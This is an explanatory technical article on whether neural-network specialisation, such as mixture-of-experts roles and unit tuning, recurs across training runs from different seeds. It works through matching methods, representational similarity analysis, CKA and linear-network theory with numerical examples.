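# Whether Learned Specialisation in Neural Networks Recurs Across Independent Training Runs

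## What it means for specialisation to recur across training runs

A neural network often divides its work as it learns. Some of its parts come to respond to animals, others to vehicles or punctuation marks, without being assigned those subjects. Researchers call this specialisation. A part is specialised if it responds to some inputs or subtasks more than to others, or if the network's performance depends on it more for some than for others. Training starts from random weights, so training the same network twice on the same data produces two different sets of weights. Experiments can test whether the same specialisation appears both times, but the answer depends a good deal on what counts as the same.

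Suppose two copies of an image network each contain eight parallel subnetworks, called experts. The copies have the same architecture and training images, and differ only in the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, most importantly the starting weights. Both reach the same accuracy. In the first copy, expert 3 responds most strongly to animals. In the second, expert 3 responds most strongly to furniture, while expert 6 responds to both animals and food. Does the second copy's expert 6 count as the same expert as the first copy's expert 3?

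*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond. They might do the same job, sit at the same place, emerge at the same point in training, stand in the same relations to other components, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. Trott wrote mainly about attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which other words each word draws on, but the list applies to experts too. On this account, corresponding components must at least do the same job, and Expert 6 may meet that minimum, depending on how much the food matters.

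### How a router divides the work

The eight-expert network is a mixture-of-experts model. For each input a small network, the router, gives every expert a score, and only the few experts with the highest scores process the input. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, write the output as

y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), summed over the k experts with the highest scores sᵢ(h).

Here h is the network's internal description of the input, and Eᵢ(h) is what expert i computes from it. The weights gᵢ(h) are the softmax of the selected experts' scores, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose k is 2 and, for a photograph of a dog, expert 3 has a score of 2.0, expert 7 has a score of 1.0 and the other experts have lower scores. The softmax of 2.0 and 1.0 is 0.73 and 0.27, so the combined output is 0.73 times expert 3's output plus 0.27 times expert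 7's. The network does not run the other six experts on this image.

"Expert 3 prefers animals" can therefore mean at least three things: that the router sends it mostly animals, that it responds most strongly to animals whatever the router sends, or that the network gets worse at animals without it. One can be true without the others. *Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) found no linear relation between the router's score for an image and the strength of the expert's response to it. Jha and colleagues measure the third sense as a knockout cost, the rise in the model's error when they mask one expert's output. Anyone claiming that specialisation recurs has to specify the measure, because the router might divide the images the same way in a new run while the experts process them differently.

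### Why experts need matching before comparison

The order of the experts in the formula's sum doesn't matter, so swapping experts 3 and 6 along with their router weights leaves the network's computation unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry, and it makes all 40,320 orderings of eight experts equivalent. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalence in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*. For top-k routing, their proof applies to inputs on which no two scores tie. For k above 1, they also prove that, degenerate cases aside, the only other change to the routing that preserves the function is shifting all the scores by the same amount. An expert contains many units, each a single artificial neuron or channel, and reordering them also preserves the function as long as their connections move with them.

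An expert's index in one run does not help identify its counterpart in another. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that, for networks whose starting weights are independent and, within each layer, identically distributed, training is equally likely to reach any reordered version of a given solution. If the experts in an eight-expert network also start on equal terms, expert 3 in one run has a one-in-eight chance of being the counterpart of expert 3 in another, assuming a counterpart exists. Comparing experts by number could therefore make two equivalent networks look unrelated.

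The usual remedy is one-to-one matching. One first computes a similarity between every expert of run A and every expert of run B, by whatever measure seems right, then looks for the pairing with the highest total. With three experts per run the table might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

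Taking the largest entry first pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with a poor match and gives a total of 1.60. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 2.05, the highest total of the six possible pairings. Checking every pairing is easy for three experts but infeasible for sixty-four.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without checking every one. It first converts similarities into dissimilarities, here 1 minus each entry. It then subtracts the smallest value in each row from that whole row, and does the same for the columns. This doesn't change which pairing is best, because every complete pairing uses exactly one cell from each row and column, so all the totals fall by the same amount. The aim is a set of zeros with one in every row and column. In the example, A1 and A2 at first have their only zero in the same column, B1. The algorithm subtracts a further 0.05 from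 both rows and adds it back to column B1, which creates a zero at A1–B2. The three zeros now give the pairing with total 2.05. The algorithm takes little compute, which grows with the cube of the number of experts.

Tran and colleagues took pairs of vision models whose four-expert layers they had trained from different seeds. They reordered the experts of one model, aligned the units inside them and blended the two models' weights. They tried all 24 orders, and with a poor order the blend performed about as badly as one made with no alignment.

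One-to-one matching has a weakness: it always returns a full set of pairs, even when the members of some pairs have little in common. In the third row of the table, A3 and B3 are paired with a similarity of 0.40 because nothing else remains. The similarity scores therefore matter more than the fact that a pairing exists.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) encountered this problem in *Convergent Learning*, one of the first studies of the subject. They trained four image classifiers from different random starting weights, reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, and tested how closely they could align the units of one network with those of another. If one network uses six units to represent human faces and another uses five, they suggest, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth face unit with an almost unrelated partner. Their alternative, semi-matching, pairs each unit with its best counterpart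 even if another unit has already taken it. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, do the same for attention heads, and so avoid the Hungarian algorithm. The drawback is that a best-match score can never be lower than the one-to-one score and is often higher. In the table above, semi-matching would pair both A1 and A2 with B1 and leave B2 unmatched, even though B2 may do something no part of run A does.

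### Three levels at which specialisation can recur

Even with the experts in the right order, "the same specialisation" can refer to different things.

- The geometry of a whole layer recurs if both runs place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart.
- The role of a module recurs if both runs contain, say, an expert that handles animals.
- The tuning of a single unit recurs if a unit in one run has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs.

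The first can hold while the other two fail. Suppose a layer has two units, and four images produce these responses, measured from each unit's average:

| Image | Run A, unit 1 | Run A, unit 2 | Run B, unit 1 | Run B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Teacup | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Truck | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

In run A, unit 1 separates animals from objects and unit 2 separates large things from small ones. In run B, unit 1 separates horses from teacups but responds equally to mice and trucks, and there is no unit for either of run A's distinctions. All six distances between the items' responses are still the same in both runs (2 between mouse and horse, for example, and 2.83 between mouse and truck), because run B's responses are run A's rotated by 45 degrees. The next layer can undo the rotation, so accuracy need not fall.

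If each unit stands for a module, removing the first module from run A leaves it unable to tell animals from objects, though it can still tell large from small. Removing the first module from run B makes it confuse horses with teacups. The two runs have exactly the same geometry, but their modules differ in role and tuning. Tangtartharakul and Storrs found a milder case within a single trained network, whose experts separated image categories in strikingly similar ways although each responded most strongly to different images.

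The level at which a study can test for recurrence depends on its measure. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) divides existing measures roughly into those that explicitly align the units of two networks and those that compare tables of similarities between inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is in the second group. Reordering the units does not change these tables, so the units don't need to be matched first. (Experts still need matching, since each has its own table.) But a measure that ignores rotations as well as reorderings gives runs A and B a perfect score.

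*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) gives two hypotheses about whether trained networks differ by rotations like this one. On the "arbitrary basis" hypothesis, networks converge on similar spaces of responses but their axes are arbitrarily rotated, so only their geometry can be compared. On the "convergent basis" hypothesis, the axes converge too, so the tuning of single units is meaningful. Only a measure that is sensitive to rotation can distinguish the two hypotheses.

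Geometry is not guaranteed to recur either. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that reordering units is only one of many changes that preserve a network's function, and that some of the others alter its geometry. For example, duplicating unit 1 of run A and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves the output the same but increases the distance between mouse and teacup from 2 to 2.83, while the distance between mouse and horse stays at 2. Theiss and colleagues construct networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated similarity tables. This proves that such pairs can exist but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them. Their smallest experiment provides some evidence that it does. They trained two-unit networks from random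 starting weights on XOR, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on, and found six distinct solutions in two families. Similarity tables from different families were nearly uncorrelated.

### Two other things called stability

Papers on specialisation also use "stable" for results that involve only one training run. Jha and colleagues studied how early a router settles on a division of tokens (words or pieces of words) among experts. They passed a fixed batch of 16,384 tokens through successive saved versions of a 64-expert language model and counted how many kept the same top-scoring expert from one version to the next. The share was about 2% at step 200, no better than chance, but rose to 60% by step 400, a tenth of the way through training, and was above 95% at the end. These figures measure stability within a single run, and a second run could settle just as early on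 a completely different division.

The other case is stability of the analysis. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit, the small set of components mainly responsible for detecting repeated segments of a protein, in protein language models. They ran the search five times on the same trained models, each time with a different seed and a new sample of proteins. In one model, ESM-3, 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any of the five circuits (about 83%) appeared in at least four, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons (about 36%).

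Those figures matter for comparing training runs, although they don't show what a retrained ESM-3 would look like. If repeating a search on an unchanged model recovers only a third of the same neurons, the search will also find low overlap between two training runs, even if the runs are identical. A study of recurrence therefore needs to measure how much its search results vary on a single model before attributing differences between runs to the seed.

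### Why interpretability needs the answer

Interpretability research usually tries to explain what trained networks compute by studying one network at a time. Bali and colleagues ask whether two teams that use the same architecture and the same data would end up with the same attention heads. If they would not, an explanation in terms of particular heads can be correct for the network under study and false for the same network retrained from a different seed. This may not matter much to someone auditing a single deployed model, at least until its developer retrains it, but it matters a great deal for claims about language models in general and for attempts to learn about the world from a network. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A feature that appears to explain a diagnosis may be an accident of the seed, so a circuit found in the model is not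 a definitive account of the disease until it has also been found in models trained from other starting weights.

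## How representational similarity analysis compares networks

The matching problem is harder in neuroscience. Nobody knows which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, and an fMRI scanner records the activity of small blocks of tissue called voxels, not single neurons. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models, whose units have no obvious counterparts among the voxels. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), they proposed comparing the distances between responses instead of the responses themselves. They demonstrated this by relating the responses of two human brain regions, early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, to models of widely varying complexity.

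Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe the responses of a brain region or network layer as a space with one dimension per neuron or unit. Each image is a point in that space, and the arrangement of the points is the representational geometry. A table of straight-line distances between cities is enough to redraw the map, but not to tell which way is north. Similarly, a table of distances between images determines their positions relative to one another, but not the direction of the axes, which are the units.

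### The procedure on four images

RSA compares two networks, or two parts of networks, in five steps.

1. Choose a set of test inputs and present the same ones to both systems.
2. Record the response of every unit in the chosen part to every input.
3. In each system separately, compute the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs. The resulting table is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
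4. List the entries above the table's diagonal. The distance from dog to cat is also the distance from cat to dog, and every image is at distance 0 from itself, so this upper triangle contains each useful number once.
5. Correlate the two lists.

Suppose a layer has two units, and they respond to a dog with (4, 0), to a cat with (3, 1), to a car with (0, 4) and to a bus with (0, 6). Unit 1 prefers animals and unit 2 prefers vehicles. The Euclidean, or straight-line, distance between dog and cat is √((4 − 3)² + (0 − 1)²) = 1.41, and the whole RDM is:

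| | Dog | Cat | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 1.41 | 5.66 | 7.21 |
| Cat | 1.41 | 0 | 4.24 | 5.83 |
| Car | 5.66 | 4.24 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Bus | 7.21 | 5.83 | 2.00 | 0 |

The upper triangle, read row by row, is 1.41, 5.66, 7.21, 4.24, 5.83, 2.00. Four images give six distances, and n images give n(n − 1)/2. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) used 1,000 images in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, so they correlated lists of 499,500 distances. The 1,854 images that Tangtartharakul and Storrs used give about 1.7 million distances.

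Individual units no longer appear from step 3 onward. An RDM has one row and one column per image, whether the layer has fifty units or five thousand, so two RDMs for the same images always line up cell by cell. Kriegeskorte and Kievit call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". However, an RDM describes the geometry of only the chosen images. If all the test images are animals, two networks can get a perfect similarity score even if they represent vehicles quite differently.

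### Rotating the responses and swapping two images

Rotating all four responses by 45 degrees about the origin moves the dog to (2.83, 2.83), the cat to (1.41, 2.83), the car to (−2.83, 2.83) and the bus to (−4.24, 4.24). The rotation preserves every distance between responses, so the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is unchanged, and the correlation between the upper triangles of the original and rotated RDMs is exactly 1.

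The units' responses have changed a good deal, though. Unit 2 used to respond weakly or not at all to animals and strongly to vehicles. Its response is now 2.83 for dog, cat and car, and higher only for bus, so it no longer prefers vehicles. The sign of Unit 1's response now separates animals from vehicles.

The opposite case swaps the original responses to the cat and the car, so that the cat produces (0, 4) and the car (3, 1). Each unit still produces the same four response strengths, but for different images. The upper triangle is now 5.66, 1.41, 7.21, 4.24, 2.00, 5.83. Spearman's correlation compares the ranks of the distances, which were 1, 4, 6, 3, 5, 2 and are now 4, 1, 6, 3, 2, 5. Four of the six ranks have moved by 3 places, so the sum of squared differences is 36, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 36)/(6 × 35), or about −0.03.

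RSA therefore tests which images a system groups together and cannot detect which unit does the grouping.

### What each distance ignores

Step 3 requires a choice of distance, and three are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance used in the example. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two responses, measured from the origin, so it does not depend on the strength of either response. Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two responses, taken across units. It equals the cosine distance after each response's average over the units is subtracted. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe correlation distance as a popular choice and note that it disregards the overall level of activity.

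Among the four images, car and bus are 2.00 apart by Euclidean distance but 0 apart by cosine distance, because (0, 4) and (0, 6) point in the same direction. Also by cosine distance, dog and cat are 0.05 apart, and cat and car are 0.68 apart. Correlation distance distinguishes only the two categories, giving 0 within animals and within vehicles, and 2 between them. This is an extreme case, because with only two units, what remains after subtracting the average can point in only two directions. The next table shows how some simple changes affect each distance.

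| Change to the responses | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | same | same | same |
| Rotate all responses about the origin | same | same | can change |
| Add one fixed pattern to the response to every image | same | can change | can change |
| Double the response to a single image | changes | same | same |
| Add the same amount to every unit, for a single image | changes | can change | same |

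Doubling the responses to all the images doubles every Euclidean distance, but the correlation in step 5 ignores that.

The second row shows that rotation can change the result of RSA with correlation distance, although RSA is commonly said to be unaffected by rotation. After the 45-degree rotation, the cat's response, (1.41, 2.83), is higher on unit 2 than on unit 1, as are those of the car and the bus, so the cat's correlation distance from both vehicles becomes 0. The dog's two responses are equal, so its correlation with anything is undefined. The effect is likely to be far smaller in real layers with many units, but Mehrer and colleagues identify it as one reason why two networks with equivalent responses can get different RDMs. When they subtracted each unit's average response over all test images before computing distances, agreement between networks rose by a fairly small amount under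 both cosine and correlation distance.

The third row matters most for experts, because Tangtartharakul and Storrs measure how strongly an expert responds to an image by the response's distance from the origin. In the original example the distances are 4 for the dog, 3.16 for the cat, 4 for the car and 6 for the bus, so an expert with these two units would count as responding most to buses. Subtracting (0, 6) from every response changes the distances to 7.21, 5.83, 2 and 0. The expert now responds most to dogs and not at all to buses, but its Euclidean RDM is unchanged. Two experts can therefore have identical geometry and opposite preferences, even without a rotation.

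The right distance measure depends on whether response strength counts as part of the representation. If later layers treat a strong response to a bus differently from a weaker one, cosine and correlation distance discard information the network uses. But differences in overall activity can also hide finer differences in pattern. Mehrer and colleagues give this as part of the reason their networks looked most alike under Euclidean distance. For their main analyses, Mehrer and colleagues use correlation distance and Tangtartharakul and Storrs use Euclidean distance, so the two studies' similarity scores can't be compared directly.

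### Pearson or Spearman

Step 5 also involves a choice of correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how close the distances in one system are to a linear function of the distances in the other, while Spearman's measures only how similarly they are ordered. If unit 2 in the example doubles all its responses, all six distances change but their order doesn't, so Spearman's correlation with the original stays at 1 and Pearson's falls to 0.99. After the swap of cat and car, Spearman's is −0.03 and Pearson's is −0.25, because Pearson's depends on how far each distance has moved as well as its rank.

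Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend the rank correlation when there is no reason to expect a linear relation, for example between an fMRI scan and a model. Pearson's correlation is easier to justify for two runs of one architecture measured with the same distance. Mehrer and colleagues square Pearson's correlation to get the proportion of variance that the two sets of distances share, which they call representational consistency. Squaring makes scores look lower, so a correlation of 0.71 becomes a consistency of 0.50. It also removes the sign, so the swapped example, with a correlation of −0.25, gets the same consistency of 0.06 as a correlation of +0.25 would.

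The number of distances can make a comparison look more precise than it is. A set of 1,000 images gives 499,500 distances, but these are far from independent, because changing a network's response to one image changes 999 of them. Kriegeskorte and Kievit write that the usual test shuffles the image labels many times and recomputes the correlation to see what chance alone would produce. Label shuffling is one of several possible null baselines.

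### Comparing every part with every other part

RSA removes the need to pair units, but a researcher who trains a four-expert network ten times still has to work out which of the forty experts correspond across runs. A second-order matrix compares all forty at once. Each expert has one RDM, and each cell of the matrix contains the correlation between two experts' RDMs. This gives 780 comparisons, most of them between experts from different runs. Tangtartharakul and Storrs built their matrix this way, using Spearman's correlation. Computing an expert's RDM requires its responses to every test image, including those the router would normally send to other experts.

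A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) records how far apart a network's responses to different images are. A second-order matrix repeats the operation, treating each RDM as a response and recording how far apart the RDMs are. Mehrer and colleagues computed 90 RDMs, one for each layer in ten runs of a nine-layer network, and compared them all to see whether a layer resembled the same layer in other runs more than it resembled neighbouring layers in its own run.

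The values in the matrix do not depend on how the experts are numbered. A researcher can search the matrix for clusters of similar experts from different runs, or apply the Hungarian algorithm to the block that compares run A with run B.

Multidimensional scaling turns such a matrix into a two-dimensional picture with one point per expert, placed so that the distances between points fit the dissimilarities as well as possible. In the four-image example, with 1 minus Spearman's correlation as the dissimilarity, the original and rotated versions are 0 apart and each is 1.03 from the swapped version, so the picture has two points on the same spot and a third 1.03 away. The horizontal and vertical directions have no meaning of their own, since turning the picture leaves all the distances the same.

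A flat picture of the dissimilarity matrix is usually only approximate. Three equally dissimilar experts can be drawn as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four cannot all be drawn the same distance apart, so some pairs will look closer than they are. A cluster in the picture therefore needs checking against the matrix. Tangtartharakul and Storrs compute their clusters from the matrix and use the picture only to display them.

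### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA, is popular in machine learning. It compares tables of similarities between images where RSA compares tables of distances. Let X be the table of one network's responses, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other network. Subtract from every column its average over the images. In its simplest form, linear CKA, the score is

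CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator multiplies each unit of one network with each unit of the other, image by image, adds up the products over the images, and then squares and sums the results. The two networks can have different numbers of units. The denominator brings the score into the range from 0 to 1, with 1 for two networks whose similarity tables are proportional.

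Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that ‖YᵀX‖², which is written in terms of pairs of units, also equals the sum of the products of corresponding cells in the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each cell of XXᵀ is the dot product of the responses to two images, which measures how similar the responses are. The kernel in the name is the function used to compute these similarities. Replacing the dot product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the Euclidean distance between two responses, puts more weight on small distances, to a degree set by the width σ.

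CKA ignores rotations and uniform scaling, so it gives the rotated example a score of 1. For the swap of cat and car, the four sums of products between the units are 3.75, −7.25, −7.25 and 13.75. Their squares add up to 308.25, and dividing by the denominator, 1,208.25, gives a CKA of 0.26. This score can't be compared directly with Spearman's −0.03, because over all 24 ways of assigning the four responses to the four images, both correlations average 0 while CKA averages 0.35.

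Kornblith and colleagues proposed using CKA to compare networks because they thought the measures then in use ignored too many differences. Several of these measures were variants of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for weighted sums of units in each network that correlate as strongly as possible. Plain CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation of the responses, including rotations and transformations that stretch some directions and squeeze others. The argument for this is that the next layer's weights can undo any such transformation.

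Kornblith and colleagues had two objections to similarity measures that ignore all invertible linear transformations. First, if a layer has at least as many units as there are test images, and its responses to them are linearly independent, an invertible linear transformation can turn those responses into any other linearly independent set. They proved that such a measure therefore gives all these layers the same score, and convolutional networks often have layers that wide. Second, networks trained from different starting weights tend in practice to share the directions that carry the most variance, and a measure that ignores the scale of the directions misses this similarity.

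They then proposed a sanity check. If two networks have the same architecture but different starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and counted how often each measure found the right layer. Guessing would be right roughly 10% of the time. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, linear regression from one layer to the other 45.4%, and the CCA variants between 1.4% and 15.1%. CKA's numerator without the normalisation scored 22.2%. The exponential version of CKA did as well as the linear one at two of its three widths but fell to 80.6% at the narrowest.

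This result was notable in 2019 because earlier work had suggested that the middle layers of separately trained networks had little in common, but it is limited evidence of recurrence. A layer can be matched correctly when its similarity is only moderate, as long as the other layers are less similar. Kornblith and colleagues also found that what two of their networks shared lay mostly in the few directions with the largest variance. The second-to-last layer had about ten such directions, the same as the number of categories to learn. CKA weights each direction by its variance, so it can be high when two networks agree on the categories and little else. Its advantage over the other measures was also specific to the convolutional networks. On the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, all the measures passed the sanity check, and one of the CCA variants was among the best.

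### Measures that respect single units

Researchers who care about single units use measures that allow fewer ways of lining up two networks. *Soft Matching Distance* expresses the difference between measures with one formula, the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all permitted matrices Q. If Q may be any rotation or reflection, the result is the Procrustes distance, which is 0 between the original and the rotated example. If Q may only reorder the units, the result is the one-to-one matching distance, which is 0 only if each unit has an exact counterpart. The average correlation between matched units is an equivalent score, and the table below compares it with the others for the four-image example.

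| Compared with the original | RSA, Spearman | RSA, Pearson | Linear CKA | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Cat and car swapped | −0.03 | −0.25 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

One-to-one matching detects the rotation, but its score of 0.89 is still high for a system that has lost its vehicle unit. The score is high because unit 2 in the rotated version still responds most to the bus, and with only four images that is enough for a correlation of 0.79 with the original unit 2. Interpreting even a unit-level score therefore requires examining the individual units.

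One-to-one matching also requires networks of equal size. Soft matching removes this requirement by letting each unit's weight be divided among several units in the other network. If one network has three units and the other six, each of the three has a weight of 1/3 to distribute, and each of the six must receive a total of 1/6. The score is the largest sum of weight times correlation that any such distribution achieves. For networks of equal size, it equals the one-to-one score.

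Semi-matching, an alternative that pairs every unit with its best partner, is misleading when one network is much wider. *Soft Matching Distance* gives the example of two three-unit networks with nothing in common and a six-unit network that in effect contains them both. Semi-matching from either small network to the large one gives a perfect score of 1, from which a reader could wrongly conclude that the small networks resemble each other. Soft matching gives 0.5 in each case, because half of each small network's weight must be assigned to unrelated units in the large one.

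*Soft Matching Distance* argues that a measure of recurrence should penalise rotations, even though the next layer's weights can undo them, because networks also apply nonlinear functions to each unit separately. The most common, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with 0. In the four-image example it leaves the original responses unchanged, since none is negative, but it changes the rotated ones. The car's (−2.83, 2.83) becomes (0, 2.83) and the bus's (−4.24, 4.24) becomes (0, 4.24), and the cat is then exactly as far from the car as from the dog. Two layers that RSA scores as identical before the ReLU therefore have different geometry after it. *Soft Matching Distance* suggests that these nonlinear functions may favour some sets of axes over others during training, which would help explain why it finds the units of separately trained image networks aligned better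 than chance.

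## Linear networks, where the conditions for identical geometry can be proved

A linear network has no nonlinear function such as ReLU between its layers, so its design favours no set of axes over any other. A two-layer linear network multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden responses, then multiplies those by W₂ to get the output, W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same output, but the two-layer version is useful to theorists because its hidden layer can differ between runs even when the output doesn't, and they can work out all the possible differences exactly.

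Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used linear networks to model how people learn about categories. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to produce its properties, such as that it can move and fly. One aim was to explain why RSA finds similar geometry in different people's brains, and even in people and monkeys, although the tuning of individual neurons varies so much. They proved that two networks trained in the same environment must have identical similarity matrices if each solves the task with the smallest possible weights, though the units of the two networks can still respond quite differently.

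A similarity matrix here is the table of dot products used in CKA, but without the centring. It determines every Euclidean distance, because the squared distance between two responses is the sum of each response's dot product with itself, minus twice their dot product with each other. Two networks with the same similarity matrix therefore have the same Euclidean RDM.

### Splitting one function between two layers

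Let W be the matrix that the task requires. Its singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ, breaks it into distinctions among inputs. Each column of V is one distinction, the matching column of U is its pattern of outputs, and the matching diagonal entry of S is its strength. In one of Saxe and colleagues' examples, where the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one distinction separates the animals from the plants. Its output pattern is positive for moving and negative for having roots.

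Suppose the hidden layer has exactly as many units as W has distinctions of nonzero strength, a number called the rank of W. Every exact solution then has the form

W₁ = G√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S G⁻¹,

where G is any invertible matrix. In the product W₂W₁, G⁻¹ meets G and the two cancel, which leaves USVᵀ. The choice of G therefore has no effect on the output.

It does affect the hidden layer. If the columns of X are the test inputs, the hidden similarity matrix is

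(W₁X)ᵀ(W₁X) = XᵀV√S (GᵀG) √S VᵀX.

If G is a rotation or reflection, GᵀG is the identity matrix I and drops out of the formula, but if G stretches some directions more than others, GᵀG changes the geometry. Infinitely many matrices stretch directions unequally, so one function is compatible with infinitely many geometries.

### Why the smallest weights fix the geometry

The size of the weights is their total squared norm, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², which is the sum of every squared weight in the network. Writing M for GᵀG and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, this total is

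tr(SM) + tr(SM⁻¹).

M is symmetric and its eigenvalues mᵢ are all positive. If pᵢ are the corresponding eigenvectors, of length 1, the total becomes

Σ (mᵢ + 1/mᵢ) pᵢᵀSpᵢ.

A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only when the number is 1. Each pᵢᵀSpᵢ is positive, so the total is smallest when every mᵢ is 1, which means that GᵀG = I. (Saxe and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a longer argument that uses Lagrange multipliers.) With this condition, the similarity matrix is XᵀVSVᵀX, which depends only on the task and the test inputs, so it is the same in every run.

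G can still be any rotation or reflection, and each choice gives the units different tuning. This is the purest case of the "arbitrary basis" hypothesis. The argument also holds when the hidden layer has spare units. G is then a tall matrix instead of a square one, and the smallest norm requires its columns to be perpendicular and of length 1.

### An example with three inputs

Let S = diag(4, 1), the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and let U and V be the identity. The network has to multiply the first input coordinate by 4 and leave the second unchanged. The test inputs are e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and their sum (1, 1), and the required outputs are (4, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 1). Here are three exact solutions.

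| | G = I | G rotates by 45 degrees | G = diag(0.25, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden response to e₁ | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | (0.5, 0) |
| Hidden response to e₂ | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| Hidden response to e₁ + e₂ | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) | (0.5, 1) |
| Distance from e₁ to e₂ | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Distance from e₁ to e₁ + e₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from e₂ to e₁ + e₂ | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
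| Total squared norm | 10 | 10 | 66.25 |

The first two solutions both have the smallest possible norm and the same distances, although unit 1 ignores e₂ in one and responds to it in the other. The third has the same outputs but different distances, which have a Spearman correlation of 0.5 and a Pearson correlation of −0.16 with those of the first. Three distances are too few for these correlations to mean much on their own, but RSA would clearly not show that the two networks compute the same function.

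The third solution has a large sum of squared weights because it splits the multiplication unevenly between the layers. The first solution multiplies the first coordinate by 4 using a weight of 2 in each layer, which gives 2² + 2² = 8. The third uses 0.5 and then 8, which gives 0.5² + 8² = 64.25.

### How training from small weights gets there

The theorem is about the smallest weights, but training mainly reduces error, so it's not obvious why it should find them. Part of the explanation is that the matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ keeps its starting value during gradient flow, an idealised form of training that takes infinitely small steps to reduce the average error over all the data (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025, *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*).

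If the starting weights are tiny, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ starts close to zero and stays there, so W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ are almost equal at the end of training. If they were exactly equal, substituting the general solution would give MSM = S, and the only M with positive eigenvalues that satisfies this is I. Small starting weights therefore lead to nearly the smallest-norm solution. For the third solution in the table, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is diag(63.75, 0). Gradient flow can reach it only from starting weights with the same difference, which must have a total squared norm of at least 63.75.

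Saxe and colleagues simulated four networks to show the effect of the starting weights. Each network had 32 hidden units and learned seven properties of four items, which were grouped into two pairs. All four items shared one property, each pair had one of its own, and so did each item. Two networks started from small weights, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.0001, and two from large weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.5. After 1,000 passes through the data, the hidden units' responses differed between the two small-weight networks and also between the two large-weight networks. The similarity matrices, however, were nearly identical for the two small-weight networks and visibly different for the two large-weight networks.

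The theory also predicts that in the small-weight networks, an item's hidden-layer similarity to itself, to the other member of its pair and to an item in the other pair will be in the ratio 1.59 to 0.59 to 0.23. With the smallest weights and inputs like these, the output similarity matrix is the square of the hidden one, so the corresponding ratio for the outputs is 3 to 2 to 1. This relationship between the two matrices also did not hold in the large-weight networks. Four networks are enough to illustrate a theorem, but they don't show how quickly agreement falls as the starting weights grow.

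Gradient flow also leaves out the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which may matter in practice. Most networks learn by SGD, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise means that W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is no longer constant. Ziyin and Chuang model the noise as a weak extra pressure towards solutions where the gradients for single examples are small. They prove that, among all the exact solutions of a deep linear network, this pressure selects one geometry, up to overall scale, whatever the starting weights. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with the proof, in which two deep linear networks, trained separately on differently transformed versions of the MNIST handwritten digits, became perfectly aligned at every pair of layers.

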